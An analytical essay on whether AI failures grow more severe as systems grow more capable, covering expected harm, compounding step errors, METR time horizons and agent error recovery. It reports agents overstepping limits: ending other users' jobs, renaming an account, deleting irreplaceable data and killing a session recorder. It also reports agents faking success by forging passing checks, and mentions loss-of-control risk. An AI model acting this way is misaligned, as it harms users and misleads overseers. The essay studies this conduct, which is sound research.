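# Whether and why AI systems make larger mistakes as they grow more complex

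## What makes one mistake larger than another

AI systems now complete more of the tasks that researchers set them, and companies give them longer jobs with less supervision. It is less clear how the remaining mistakes change. A common claim is that mistakes grow larger as the systems grow more complex, so that failures become rarer but each does more damage. This claim combines several ideas, some of which can be true while others are false, and testing any of them requires a definition of what makes one mistake larger than another.

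Most of the systems discussed here contain a language model, a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers train it on a very large body of writing, adjusting its internal numbers, called parameters, to improve its predictions, and then train it further to follow instructions. A language model on its own returns only text, but it can be connected to tools, which are pieces of software it can call, such as a web search, a database query or a payment form. An agent is a language model that uses tools in a loop. It calls a tool, takes in the result and chooses the next action, and it continues until the task ends or someone stops it. Researchers compare models and agents on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Benchmark reports usually give the share of tasks completed, so a misspelt name and a deleted database count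 the same.

### Rate, severity and expected harm

The error rate is the share of attempts that fail, while severity is how much harm one failure does. *AI Harmonics* (2025), a framework for assessing AI risk, follows the research organisation MITRE in defining severity as the magnitude of negative impacts on anything from a single person or asset to society as a whole. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) rates severity by how far the harm could spread, whether anyone can reverse it, how much autonomy the agent had when it failed, and whether someone could detect the problem before harm occurred. It bases its ratings of particular failures on judgement, not measured losses.

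A mistake can be larger simply because it affects more people or things. *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* quotes an account of one example from Anthropic's testing of the model, which the company announced in April 2026. A researcher asked an earlier version to end one evaluation job that had stopped giving useful results. The model ended all similar jobs, for all users, despite specific warnings to be careful. If it had ended only one wrong job, the misunderstanding would have been much the same, but the harm would have been far smaller.

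Conditional severity is the average severity counted over failures only. The average leaves successes out, so a system that fails half as often, with the same mixture of failures, keeps the same conditional severity. Expected harm combines it with the error rate:

expected harm per task = probability of failure × average severity of a failure

An agent that fails on 2% of tasks, at an average cost of $50 per failure, has an expected harm of $1 per task, or $1,000 over a thousand tasks. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), which proposes a so far untested method for evaluating AI systems, points out that expected harms add up this way even when failures come in clusters. Clustering changes how much harm a bad week can do, but not the average harm.

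The product of probability and damage comes from engineering risk analysis. TU Delft's *Definition of Risk*, a chapter of an engineering textbook, gives it as an often-used definition of risk and extends it to many scenarios by summing the product for each one. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) credit the product to Kaplan and Garrick (1981), who warned against it in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*.

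Kaplan and Garrick define risk by asking what can happen, how likely it is, and what the consequences are. Each scenario forms a triplet with its probability and damage, and the risk is the whole set of triplets. They found "probability times consequence" misleading because it equates a rare disaster with a frequent minor loss. A one-in-ten chance of losing $100 and a one-in-100,000 chance of losing $1 million both have an expected loss of $10, but the larger loss could bankrupt a firm that would barely notice the smaller one. They therefore arranged scenarios by damage and plotted, for each level, the probability of that much damage or more. They treated the whole curve as the risk and its average as only one fact about it. Aven (2010) lists both expected loss and the set of triplets among the definitions of risk.

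Srivastava also separates the two for AI systems. He asks for a stressed loss in addition to the expected loss. The stressed loss is the loss under a stated scenario that is severe but plausible, and it requires no probability. For an agent that issues refunds, the scenario might be a night in which it approves every request.

A failure and a harm are also different events. A clerk may catch a wrong payment before it leaves the bank, and a system can do harm while working exactly as its owner intended. For harm that does begin with a failure, Srivastava uses three factors:

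expected loss = probability of failure × probability that the failure leads to harm × average severity of that harm

If a failure caught in time counts as zero damage, conditional severity is the share of failures that get past the people and software meant to stop them, multiplied by the average damage those failures do. It can therefore rise because a larger share gets through or because each harmful failure does more damage.

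*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) makes the same point with a formula modelled on credit risk, where a lender's loss depends on how much of a bad loan it recovers. Severity is the size of the damage multiplied by the share not recovered. The recovered share is the probability of detecting the error in time multiplied by the probability of repairing it once detected. For example, if a mistake would cost $1,000 unrepaired, and staff detect 90% of such mistakes in time and repair 80% of those, they recover 72% and the average loss is $280. If detection drops to 50%, the average loss from the same mistake is $600.

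### Three things called complexity

"Complexity" can refer to the scale of a model, meaning its size and the amount of data and computing used to train it. It can also refer to the length and difficulty of a task, which researchers often express as the time a skilled person would need, or to the number of parts in the system around the model. Srivastava analyzes the model together with its prompts, tools, permissions, memory, data sources and safeguards, and calls this whole the "configured system."

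A model's size and the complexity of the system it runs in can vary separately. A very large model can answer one short question with no tools, and a small one can run in a workflow with dozens. In commercial products the two tend to increase together, which makes comparisons between generations hard to interpret. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) describes Mythos Preview as significantly more capable than any of the company's earlier models, and adds that people use it more autonomously. If its mistakes do more damage than its predecessor's, either change could be the cause. To separate the two effects, an experimenter would have to change the model while keeping the tasks and permissions fixed, then change the tasks and permissions while keeping the model fixed.

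The parts may also affect the error rate. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026), an earlier paper by Srivastava and a co-author, assumes that more automation doesn't change the probability of failure and can raise only the chance that a failure causes harm. Srivastava drops this assumption in *R-BED*, arguing that a model that behaves acceptably in isolation can overstep its authority once it has tools and permissions and handles text from untrusted sources.

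### Three readings of the claim

Taken most literally, the claim that AI systems make larger mistakes as they grow more complex means that their failures on the same tasks become more severe. A fair test would give an old model and a new one identical tasks, tools and permissions, and run each many times. Graders would then rate every failure on a scale chosen in advance, without knowing which model produced it. A higher average rating for the new model's failures would support the claim, and an equal or lower one would count against it. Testing the stronger claim that severe failures become more frequent per attempt would require counting severe failures over all attempts.

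Severe failures are rare, so testing for them takes many trials. According to Srivastava, showing with 95% confidence that a failure rate is below 1% takes 299 trials without a failure, and showing that it is below 0.1% takes 2,995. These figures assume that the trials are independent and resemble real use. A benchmark of a few hundred tasks can therefore provide a good deal of information about common errors but almost none about severe failures that occur once in a thousand tasks.

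On a different reading, failures on the same tasks become fewer, but people find them harder to foresee or catch. Severity in the narrow sense need not change. Researchers can test this reading by measuring the share of failures that reviewers and automatic checks catch before any damage, and whether users can tell beforehand which tasks will go wrong, for instance from the system's reported confidence. A falling catch rate would support the reading, and a steady or rising one would count against it. A falling catch rate can outweigh a large gain in accuracy. If an old system fails 100 times and reviewers catch 90 of the failures, 10 get through. If a new system fails only 16 times, more than 10 failures get through once reviewers catch fewer than 37.5% of them.

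Anthropic argues, in a passage of its Mythos Preview documentation reproduced in *excerpts and notes on mythos model card*, that more capable models often choose methods less intuitive to the average user, which makes casual oversight harder. Anthropic knows its own model closely, but this argument doesn't measure how many errors reviewers miss.

The claim can also be about total harm, which may rise because people give better systems harder tasks and more authority, even if those systems would do better than their predecessors on the old tasks. Anthropic makes this argument too, saying that users have an incentive to watch a capable model less closely and that such a model can cause greater harm when it does act wrongly. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* quotes the company's comparison with mountaineering,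 in which a careful, seasoned guide may put clients in greater danger than a careless novice, presumably because clients follow the seasoned guide up harder routes.

Only records from actual use can settle whether total harm rises as AI systems are used more and given more authority. Those records have to cover the harm done, the number of tasks and the permissions the system held. A rising count of incidents proves little if the number of tasks is unknown. It also matters what would have happened without the system. Srivastava measures incremental loss, which is the loss with the system minus the loss in a stated baseline without it. Incremental loss can be negative. For example, an agent may do more total damage than last year's agent and still do less than the people who used to do the work.

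Anthropic's risk ratings partly fit the total-harm reading. In April 2026 it described Mythos Preview as apparently its best-aligned model to date, meaning the one whose conduct best matched what the company intended, and rated the overall risk as "very low, but higher than for previous models". By September it rated the risk of catastrophic harm from alignment problems as low rather than very low, and attributed the change to greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. These ratings show that a developer can believe a model behaves better and also poses more risk. However, they are expert judgements about possible catastrophes, and the April assessment expressly excludes "honest mistakes", so they do not show that ordinary errors have become more harmful.

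### Rising severity with fewer errors

An invented example shows how the literal reading can easily mislead. An old model and a new one attempt the same 1,000 tasks, and graders sort the errors into minor and severe. In the last two rows, the errors are weighted using two of the weights from Rabanser and colleagues, 0.25 for a low-severity violation and 1 for a high-severity one.

| | Old model | New model |
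|---|---|---|
| Minor errors | 90 | 12 |
| Severe errors | 10 | 4 |
| Error rate | 10% | 1.6% |
| Severe share of all errors | 10% | 25% |
| Conditional severity | 0.33 | 0.44 |
| Expected harm over 1,000 tasks | 32.5 | 7 |

The new model makes fewer severe errors than the old one, 4 instead of 10, but they now account for one in four failures instead of one in ten. The share rose because the improvement removed 87% of the minor errors and only 60% of the severe ones. Anyone who looked only at the failures would conclude that the new model makes graver mistakes. Conditional severity, meaning how severe errors are when they occur, can therefore rise without any error becoming more common.

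The weights are open to objection. Srivastava refuses to turn ranked categories into numbers and average them, because nothing guarantees that a severe error is four times as bad as a minor one. Here, though, minor and severe errors both became less frequent, so expected harm falls by between 60% and 87% whatever the weights. Kaplan and Garrick's curve also shows an improvement, without using weights. The new curve lies below the old one at both levels of severity, with the chance of at least a minor error on a task dropping from 10% to 1.6% and the chance of a severe one from 1% to 0.4%.

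Total harm would have risen, reversing the verdict, if each of the new model's four severe errors was more than about seven times as harmful as each of the old model's ten. A severity scale that stops at 1 would not show this difference, so a study would have to record actual losses to detect it. The counts are also small. If both models' errors had the same underlying chance of being severe, the new model's 16 errors would include four or more of the 14 severe ones about one time in ten.

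The verdict also depends on the number of tasks staying at 1,000. Suppose the owner of the new model gives it 3,000 tasks of the same kind because of its record. At the same rates, it would make 12 severe errors, two more than the old model did. It would match the old model's count of severe errors at 2,500 tasks and, under the weights in the table, its total harm at about 4,640. Both numbers would be lower if the tasks were harder or the new model had wider permissions.

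## How small errors add up over many steps

An agent that works for hours takes many steps, and a mistake at any of them may spoil the result. The simplest model of this supposes that a task has N steps, that each step succeeds with the same probability p however the others went, and that the task succeeds only if every step does. The probabilities then multiply:

probability that the task succeeds = p × p × … × p (N times) = p^N

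An agent that makes an error on 1% of steps completes 90% of 10-step tasks but 37% of 100-step tasks. The table extends the calculation to lower error rates.

| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | Length at which half the tasks succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% | 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% | 693 steps |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 6,931 steps |

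When the per-step error rate is small, the chance of completing a task depends almost entirely on the expected number of mistakes, which is the number of steps multiplied by the error rate. If one mistake is expected, about 37% of tasks succeed, whether they have 100 steps with a 1% error rate or 1,000 steps with a 0.1% error rate. Completing half of all 1,000-step tasks requires a per-step success rate of about 99.93%. Completing nine in ten requires about 99.99%, or one mistake in roughly 9,500 steps.

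A better model can therefore fail more often than the one it replaced if it is used on longer jobs. An agent with a 1% error rate per step completes 90% of its 10-step jobs. A successor with a 0.1% error rate per step completes 82% of its 200-step jobs. This calculation covers how often jobs fail, not how severe each failure is, but total harm rises with the failure rate unless the failures become milder.

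When some steps are harder than others, the average success rate per step can mislead. If a task has 99 steps that never fail and one that fails half the time, the average is 99.5%, and the formula gives a 61% chance of completing the task. The true chance is 50%, and the only way to raise it is to lower the error on the one unreliable step, for instance by having several copies of the model vote on it.

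### LeCun's argument about generated text

Yann LeCun, a computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award, has used the same formula in talks since 2023 to argue that today's language models cannot become reliable. These models write one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, predicting each from the text so far. LeCun pictures all possible texts as a tree that branches at every token, with the correct answers in a small part of it. Each new token has some probability e of taking the text out of that part. If e is the same for every token and independent of what came before, and if no later token can bring the text back, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)^n, which shrinks towards zero as n grows. LeCun concludes that the problem comes from writing one token after another, and that only a different design would remove it.

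Independence is the weakest of these premises, and LeCun himself called it a very strong assumption in a 2024 interview. Errors tend to cluster, because a model that misunderstands a question gets many tokens wrong, while one that understands it may get none wrong. Suppose 1% of tokens are wrong on average, but all the errors fall in one answer in ten, where 10% of tokens are wrong. About 90% of 100-token answers are then correct, compared with 37% if the errors were independent.

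Whether a text can return to the correct answers after leaving them depends on what counts as leaving. If any false statement counts, a model can often return by noticing the mistake and correcting it a few lines later. If only mistakes that no continuation could repair count, then e is much smaller than the rate at which a reader would find faults, since most slips are repairable and many deviations, such as an odd word or a longer route to the same proof, do no harm. The argument needs departures to be both frequent and permanent, and it is hard to find one definition under which they are. Models have also become better at repairing their mistakes. Researchers at METR, a non-profit organisation that tests the capabilities of AI models, read transcripts of 63 agent runs and reported that newer models adapted to their mistakes much more, where older ones repeated actions that had not worked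 (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*).

Even if every premise held, the conclusion would apply only to infinitely long texts. A 1,000-token answer is correct about 90% of the time if the per-token error rate e is about 0.01%, and nothing in the argument implies that e should stop falling before it reaches that level. The length of task a model can complete at a useful success rate, and how quickly that length grows, matter more in practice.

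### METR's time horizon

METR measures a task's length by the time it takes a skilled person. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it would succeed half the time, and its 80% horizon is the shorter length at which it would succeed 80% of the time. Neither number measures how long an agent works. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they take fewer actions. A horizon in minutes therefore doesn't convert directly into a number of steps.

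To estimate a horizon, METR pays professionals to attempt its tasks, which come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and takes an average of the successful times. It then runs each model six times per task, with software scoring the results. Finally, it fits a curve that relates success to the logarithm of human time:

probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, h is the 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the task length at which (t/h)^β equals one quarter.

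In January 2026, METR (2026) put the 50% horizon at 3.5 minutes for the March 2023 version of GPT-4, 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 214 minutes for GPT-5 and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 (confidence interval 170 to 729 minutes). The doubling time was 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. Measurements of longer horizons are less certain. Of the 228 tasks, 31 would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of those and estimated the rest. When it added Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that values above 16 hours were unreliable.

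METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out in November, and its full title adds that measuring these capabilities is becoming more difficult. The update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review. The article gives a doubling time of four months on the earlier plot and reports weaker results where success takes judgement. Models also designed evaluations for METR staff, who found none of them useful.

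The growth rate appears to be more reliable than the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data while allowing for uncertainty in the human times. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%, and a systematic error as large as the spread between individuals would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

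A steady trend on these tasks may still be a poor guide to ordinary work. Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) points out that OpenAI's own 80% horizon on its internal work grew far more slowly between June and October than extrapolations from METR's chart predict. Naam attributes much of the gap to benchmarks that favour tidy tasks with answers that software can check. METR accepts that its tasks are cleaner than most paid work, and describes a two-hour task as one that a new hire or freelancer without background knowledge could do in two hours.

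### A half-life for AI agents

Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, noticed that METR's early data looked much like the independent-step formula. He replaced steps with minutes of human time and assumed that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute, provided it hasn't failed already. Statisticians call this chance the hazard rate. If it is constant, success declines as radioactive material decays:

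probability of success = 2^(−t/T)

T is the agent's half-life, or 50% horizon. Doubling the length of a task squares the probability of success, so an agent that completes half of its one-day jobs completes a quarter of its two-day jobs. Under this model, METR's January figures imply that the chance of failure per minute of human work fell from 18% for the early GPT-4 to 0.2% for Claude Opus 4.5.

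One rationale for the formula is that a task is a chain of equally long subtasks, each with the same independent chance of failure, and the agent must complete them all. Ord needed only the weaker assumption that a 60-minute task is as hard as any set of shorter tasks that add up to 60 minutes. Judging by eye, he found that his curve fitted the data roughly as well as METR's, with one adjustable number instead of two. He said that a formal test was still to come. If the chain explanation were right, it would suggest that agents are poor at recovering from an earlier mistake to complete a task.

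If a model fails at a constant rate, the ratios between its horizons at different success rates are fixed. Its 80% horizon must be log 0.8 / log 0.5 = 0.32 of its 50% horizon, its 90% horizon about a seventh and its 99% horizon about a seventieth. Ord tested the 80% prediction on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose 80% and 50% horizons were 15 and 59 minutes. He thought their ratio of 0.25 was close enough to 0.32, given the noise. The ratios for later models are further from 0.32. The table uses METR's first published figures for each model.

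| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio | 80% horizon if the rate were constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 min | 15 min | 0.25 | 19 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 27 min | 0.09 | 1 h 33 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14 h 30 min | 1 h 3 min | 0.07 | 4 h 40 min |

If Opus 4.5 failed at a constant rate, with a half-life of 4 hours 49 minutes, it would fail on 6% of 27-minute tasks, but METR's curve has it failing on 20%. That half-life is METR's estimate of the model's 50% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. The estimate is very uncertain, with an interval from 110 to 1,268 minutes. Even if the 50% horizon were 110 minutes, the 80% horizon of 27 minutes would be only 0.25 times as long, while a constant rate implies 0.32. The comparison is even less precise for Mythos Preview, because METR's suite cannot measure 50% horizons precisely above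 16 hours. A constant rate would put its 80% horizon at 5 hours or more.

Differences between tasks can produce this gap without any change in how agents fail. If an agent's half-life is 10 minutes on half of the tasks and 10 hours on the other half, its overall 50% horizon is just under 44 minutes and its 80% horizon is about 7 minutes. The ratio is roughly one sixth, even though the failure rate is constant within each task. Ord had raised this possibility in a footnote. There is strong evidence for such differences. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, METR reports that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it had had a 50% chance of success on every one of these tasks, six runs would have all succeeded or all failed on about 3% of them.

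Part of the gap may come from how METR fits its curves. It fits a single slope to each model, so the few long tasks help determine where the curve passes through 80% among the short ones. In March 2026 it corrected a mistake in regularisation, a penalty on the fitted curve that usually flattens the slope. A flatter slope would exaggerate the gap in the earlier figures for both Opus models.

The time a task takes humans is also an uneven measure of how hard it is for AI systems. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks taking humans between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI systems, while longer ones become steadily harder. Opus 4.5's 27-minute time horizon is near the top of that range, where a small change in the measured success rate can change the horizon a lot.

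Ord later dropped the constant hazard rate. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), he accepted a new analysis that used a Weibull curve. The curve has an additional parameter, k, that sets whether the hazard rate falls (k below 1), stays level (k equal to 1) or rises (k above 1) during a task. Every model had a k below 1, typically about 0.6, while people had a k of 0.37. A k of 0.6 implies a ratio of 0.15 between the 80% and 50% horizons, which left Opus 4.5's ratio of 0.09 unexplained, and Ord said this puzzled him.

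His new conclusion has the same problem as the old one, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks looks like a falling hazard rate. Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that whenever the 80% horizon of a curve of METR's type is at most a quarter of its 50% horizon, some mixture of constant-rate tasks reproduces the curve exactly. A curve of success against task length alone therefore cannot show how the risk changes within a task. The ratios for Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 rule out a single half-life for all tasks, but each task could still have its own.

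Repeated runs can help show whether the hazard rate changes during a task. If the rate is constant, the chance that two runs of a one-hour task both succeed should equal the chance that one run of an equally demanding two-hour task does. If the rate falls as a task goes on, the longer run should succeed more often than the pair, and if it rises, less often. Zhao applied this test to METR's records and found no model whose results clearly indicated a falling rate. In METR's older data, the results for all five models with the longest horizons pointed to a rising rate when he compared runs launched at different times. In the newer data, the results for nine of ten models did when he used every pair of runs, but none did when he kept only the tasks that people had been timed on.

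The test assumes that runs are independent and that the mix of difficulty is the same at every length, and the data can't confirm either assumption. A rising risk could mean that errors compound, or that difficulty for an AI system grows faster than the time a task takes a human. Zhao's work is a single-author preprint, and I would give more weight to its negative finding, that the data do not show a falling risk, than to its positive one.

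These disagreements matter most at high success rates. Ord notes that the Weibull curve gives a 99% horizon one-twentieth as long as METR's type of curve does, and that the data don't favour either curve. METR reports no 99% horizon because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short.

### Lengthening tasks step by step

METR's list uses different tasks at different lengths, so length and difficulty vary together. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tries to separate them with HORIZON, a benchmark that extends short tasks into longer ones. The paper defines a task's length as the smallest number of useful actions that could complete it, so an agent's wasted attempts don't count. Finding and buying wireless headphones for under $200, for example, takes eight actions.

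Wang and colleagues lengthened tasks in two ways. The first adds steps that every correct solution must include, such as one or two permission checks in an operating-system task or two or three filters in a database query. The second joins separate short tasks into one job, which adds some work in switching between them and checking that one hasn't disturbed another. Each level of the benchmark keeps the tasks of the level below and adds longer ones. They ran GPT-5-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet, both 2025 models, on more than 700 tasks involving websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots. They repeated each set three times and collected over 3,100 trajectories.

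Success in HORIZON did not decline as p^N predicts. With a 90% chance at each subtask, the formula gives 90%, 81%, 73%, 66% and 59% for one to five subtasks, with the steepest decline at the start. Observed success held steady or slipped gradually over the first extensions, then dropped sharply from partial success to almost none. The drop came at very low extension levels for web tasks, and success on robot tasks fell steeply with even a small extension, while operating-system and database tasks kept a moderate success rate for longer. After the drop, the two models performed almost equally badly in every domain except robotics.

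Success that holds steady and then drops sharply suggests that the risk per added subtask increases with length, as Zhao's results for the strongest models also hint. However, the levels count subtasks, and some subtasks add more actions than others, so part of the drop may reflect jobs that grew faster than the level number. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) also reports a rising risk, but it is weaker evidence because its projections don't follow from its own formula. A per-step success rate of 61% gives 2% over eight steps, but the paper states 42%.

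Wang and colleagues had a language model sort the failed trajectories into seven types of failure. They attributed 72.5% of failures to errors made during the work, including misread instructions, bad plans and mistakes built on earlier mistakes, and 27.5% to limits of the agent's design, such as lost memory or a forgotten constraint. The labels are only moderately reliable. On 40 trajectories, two human experts had an agreement score of 0.61, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, while the model and one of the experts scored 0.84. Even so, several of these types break the assumption behind p^N that every step has the same chance of success, since forgetting a constraint or building on a wrong result changes the agent's chance of success at the next step.

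## Errors that go unnoticed and lead to more errors

Later steps in an agent's run depend on what earlier steps leave behind. A step may edit a file, save a note or send a message, and its result is added to the context, the text the model reads before choosing its next action. If the step was wrong, what it leaves behind is wrong too. A later step can then be reasonable given that material and still take the task further from its goal.

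*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen et al., 2026) describes a run of this kind in a simulated software company. An agent had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner, through the company chat, where to find a code repository, then copy the repository and start a server. The agent, which had administrator rights, renamed its own account "Alex Turner" and sent the question to a different colleague. For the remaining 81 turns it reported that it was waiting for a reply. The run ended after 22 minutes with nothing copied and the account still under its new name. Waiting would have been sensible if the message had reached the right person, so none of the waiting turns looks like a mistake when read alone.

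### Repairing errors before they spread

The formula p^N treats every wrong step as fatal. If the agent instead repairs a share s of its errors before they do harm, only the unrepaired ones count:

probability that the task succeeds = (1 − e × (1 − s))^N

An agent that makes an error on 1% of steps and repairs none of them completes 37% of its 100-step tasks. If it repairs 90% of its errors, its effective error rate is 0.1%, the same as if it had made a tenth as many errors, and it completes 90% of the tasks.

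A model that makes fewer errors could therefore fail more tasks. Suppose a newer model makes errors on only 0.5% of steps, but its errors are subtler and it corrects just half of them. It then leaves errors uncorrected on 0.25% of steps, so it completes 78% of 100-step tasks, while the older model completes 90%.

The formula assumes that repairs happen immediately, take no extra steps and remove all effects of the error. These assumptions don't fit an error that stays in a file for fifty steps, because later work may already depend on it.

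### A model with three states

Wang, Wen and colleagues use a model that allows for such delays. At any moment a run is sound, contaminated or failed. A contaminated run contains an error that the agent could still repair, and a failed run is beyond rescue. At each step:

- a sound run becomes contaminated with probability q;
- a contaminated run becomes sound again with probability r, fails with probability b, and otherwise stays contaminated;
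- a failed run stays failed.

They illustrate the model with q at 3% and b at 5%. If the agent never repairs anything, about 11% of runs have not failed after 100 steps, and fewer than half of those are sound. If it has a 25% chance of repairing a contaminated run at each step, about 64% have not failed, and nearly all of those are sound.

The reason is that a contaminated run can either fail or be repaired, and the chance that it fails is b / (b + r). Without repair, that chance is 100%. When r is 25%, it is one in six, so an error rate of 3% of steps does roughly as much damage as a 0.5% rate with no repairs.

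Repair usually starts with detection, so Wang, Wen and colleagues conclude that survival on long runs depends mainly on r. More exactly, it depends on how r compares with b, the rate at which contamination becomes irreversible. An agent that can delete a live database has a higher b than one that edits a draft, so it needs faster detection to be as safe. The numbers are illustrative, not fitted to real runs.

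Agents also often fail to repair the errors they detect. The same researchers had the language model Claude annotate 95 failed runs of systems in which several agents work together, tracing each failure back to its earliest fault. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the failure, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it. An agent or a tool flagged a problem in 31% of runs, but no response fully removed the fault. Typically the agent made a new plan that changed its next action but kept the assumption that caused the problem. Restoring the agent's earlier state would have been enough in 35 runs. In 56 others, the fault was in a plan, a task brief or a stopping rule that the agent would have followed again after being restored.

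No human checked these annotations against a second opinion, though in 59% of the runs that had human labels, the fault Claude identified was within one step of the one people had marked as decisive. The sample also excludes runs in which an agent repaired its error and succeeded, so the study provides little evidence about how often repair works.

### First mistakes in 2,518 runs

In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied 2,518 runs, including successful ones as well as failures. Of these, 1,851 were computer-use tasks in a text terminal, 565 were software repairs and 102 were biological data analyses. Runs averaged about 30 steps in the first two domains and 10 in the third, and the longest had 200. The public benchmark TRAVERSE contains 1,423 of the runs.

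A step counted as a mistake if the agent committed to a decision that changed something (reading a file didn't count), the decision was wrong on the evidence available at the time, and it led the task away from a solution. Two annotators independently looked for the first mistake in each run, and a third settled disagreements. The first two annotators' agreement score was 0.77 on whether a run contained a mistake and 0.73 on where the first one was. A run "recovered" if the agent completed the task anyway. Two language models judged from the agent's written reasoning whether it ever acknowledged the mistake.

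The annotators marked a first mistake in 1,122 runs. Agents recovered in 30.5% of these and never acknowledged the mistake in 38.5%. When nothing had visibly broken, they caught the mistake in only about one run in seven. In 72.6% of the runs they carried on, taking new actions or declaring the task done. Rahman and colleagues call the combination of no recovery, no acknowledgement and carrying on the "failure signature", but all three occurred together in only 13.7% of the runs. If the three were independent, they would occur together in about 19%. The researchers describe the recovery and detection figures as directional because they rest on smaller samples.

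Agents were much more likely to take a wrong step right after another wrong step. In software engineering, 40.4% of steps after a wrong step were also wrong, compared with 3.0% after a correct one, a roughly 14-fold difference. In computer use, the figures were 58.1% and 5.3%, a roughly 11-fold difference. These rates imply that streaks of wrong steps average 1.7 steps in software engineering and 2.4 in computer use. The streaks are short, but an agent that returns to correct steps has not necessarily undone the damage. The language-model judges also classified mistakes as new or as consequences of earlier ones, and the share of new mistakes fell from 58% in the first third of a run to 39% in the last third.

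A first mistake made failure likelier without deciding the outcome, as the full count shows.

| | Task solved | Task not solved | Share not solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| First mistake marked | 343 | 779 | 69% |
| No mistake marked | 808 | 588 | 42% |

In 588 of the 1,367 failures (43%), the annotators marked no wrong step. Rahman and colleagues call these diffuse failures and describe them as building up through several weak decisions. The labels don't show whether a failure built up this way, came from a mistake the annotators missed, or occurred because the agent couldn't do the task. The researchers' central conclusion, that agents fail on long tasks because they rarely catch and reverse a single early mistake, therefore applies to at most 57% of the failures.

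The diffuse failures also inflate another of their results. About 84% of failed runs in software engineering and computer use ended on a step labelled correct, with no sign that anything had gone wrong. About half of those runs had no marked mistake, so they fit that description automatically.

After a first mistake, software engineering agents failed to acknowledge the error in 76% of cases but still solved 72% of the tasks, while computer-use agents usually acknowledged the error but solved only 19%. Within each domain, acknowledging the mistake made almost no difference to recovery, which was 76% either way in software engineering and 18% against 16% in computer use. Rahman and colleagues attribute the contrast between domains to feedback. Tests show a software agent when its change is wrong and when it is fixed, while a terminal task often offers neither signal. This is plausible, but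 the two domains also differ in difficulty, and nobody varied the feedback while keeping the tasks fixed. If the explanation is right, most of the repair rate r in software engineering comes from the tests rather than the agent's own reasoning, and the same agent could recover much less often in work without tests.

### Damage in runs scored as solved

A scoring program that checks only the final result can miss harm done along the way. In one run that passed, the agent got the error "No space left on device" and cleared the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment. Another agent deleted its environment's installed packages, and a third killed the process recording its session.

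Rahman and colleagues audited all the runs for such actions, using a keyword search and language-model judges. The main judge flagged 65 unsafe actions, mostly overwriting files, deleting data and destroying databases. None was necessary for the task, 75% were irreversible, and the agent acknowledged no risk in 97% of cases. The step labels marked 54% of the unsafe actions as correct, and a keyword search alone would have missed 77%.

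Of the 1,151 runs scored as solved, between 3 and 14 (0.3% to 1.2%) included an irreversible destructive action, depending on the judge. Many of the unsafe actions came late in long runs, when the context was filling up and the agent was freeing resources to continue, so longer tasks may create occasions for damage that short ones don't. The audit doesn't compare stronger models with weaker ones.

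Some agents also faked success by writing placeholder solutions, simulating a finished run or forging a passing check. They did so most often in open-ended scientific tasks that had no automatic check to catch this. A user who relies on a fabricated result may be worse off than one whose agent reports that it failed.

### Errors that cause errors, and hard tasks that cause both

Hard tasks produce clusters of errors even if no step affects another, so the 11- to 14-fold increase doesn't show that one error causes the next. Suppose 90% of runs are on easy tasks, where 1% of steps are wrong, and 10% are on hard tasks, where 40% are wrong, and that steps within a run are independent. A wrong step is then followed by another 33% of the time, and a correct step is followed by a wrong one 3.5% of the time. The ratio is more than nine, close to what Rahman and colleagues measured, even though a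 wrong step here is only a sign that the task is probably hard. They pooled runs of different tasks and models, so difficulty probably accounts for a good part of their ratio.

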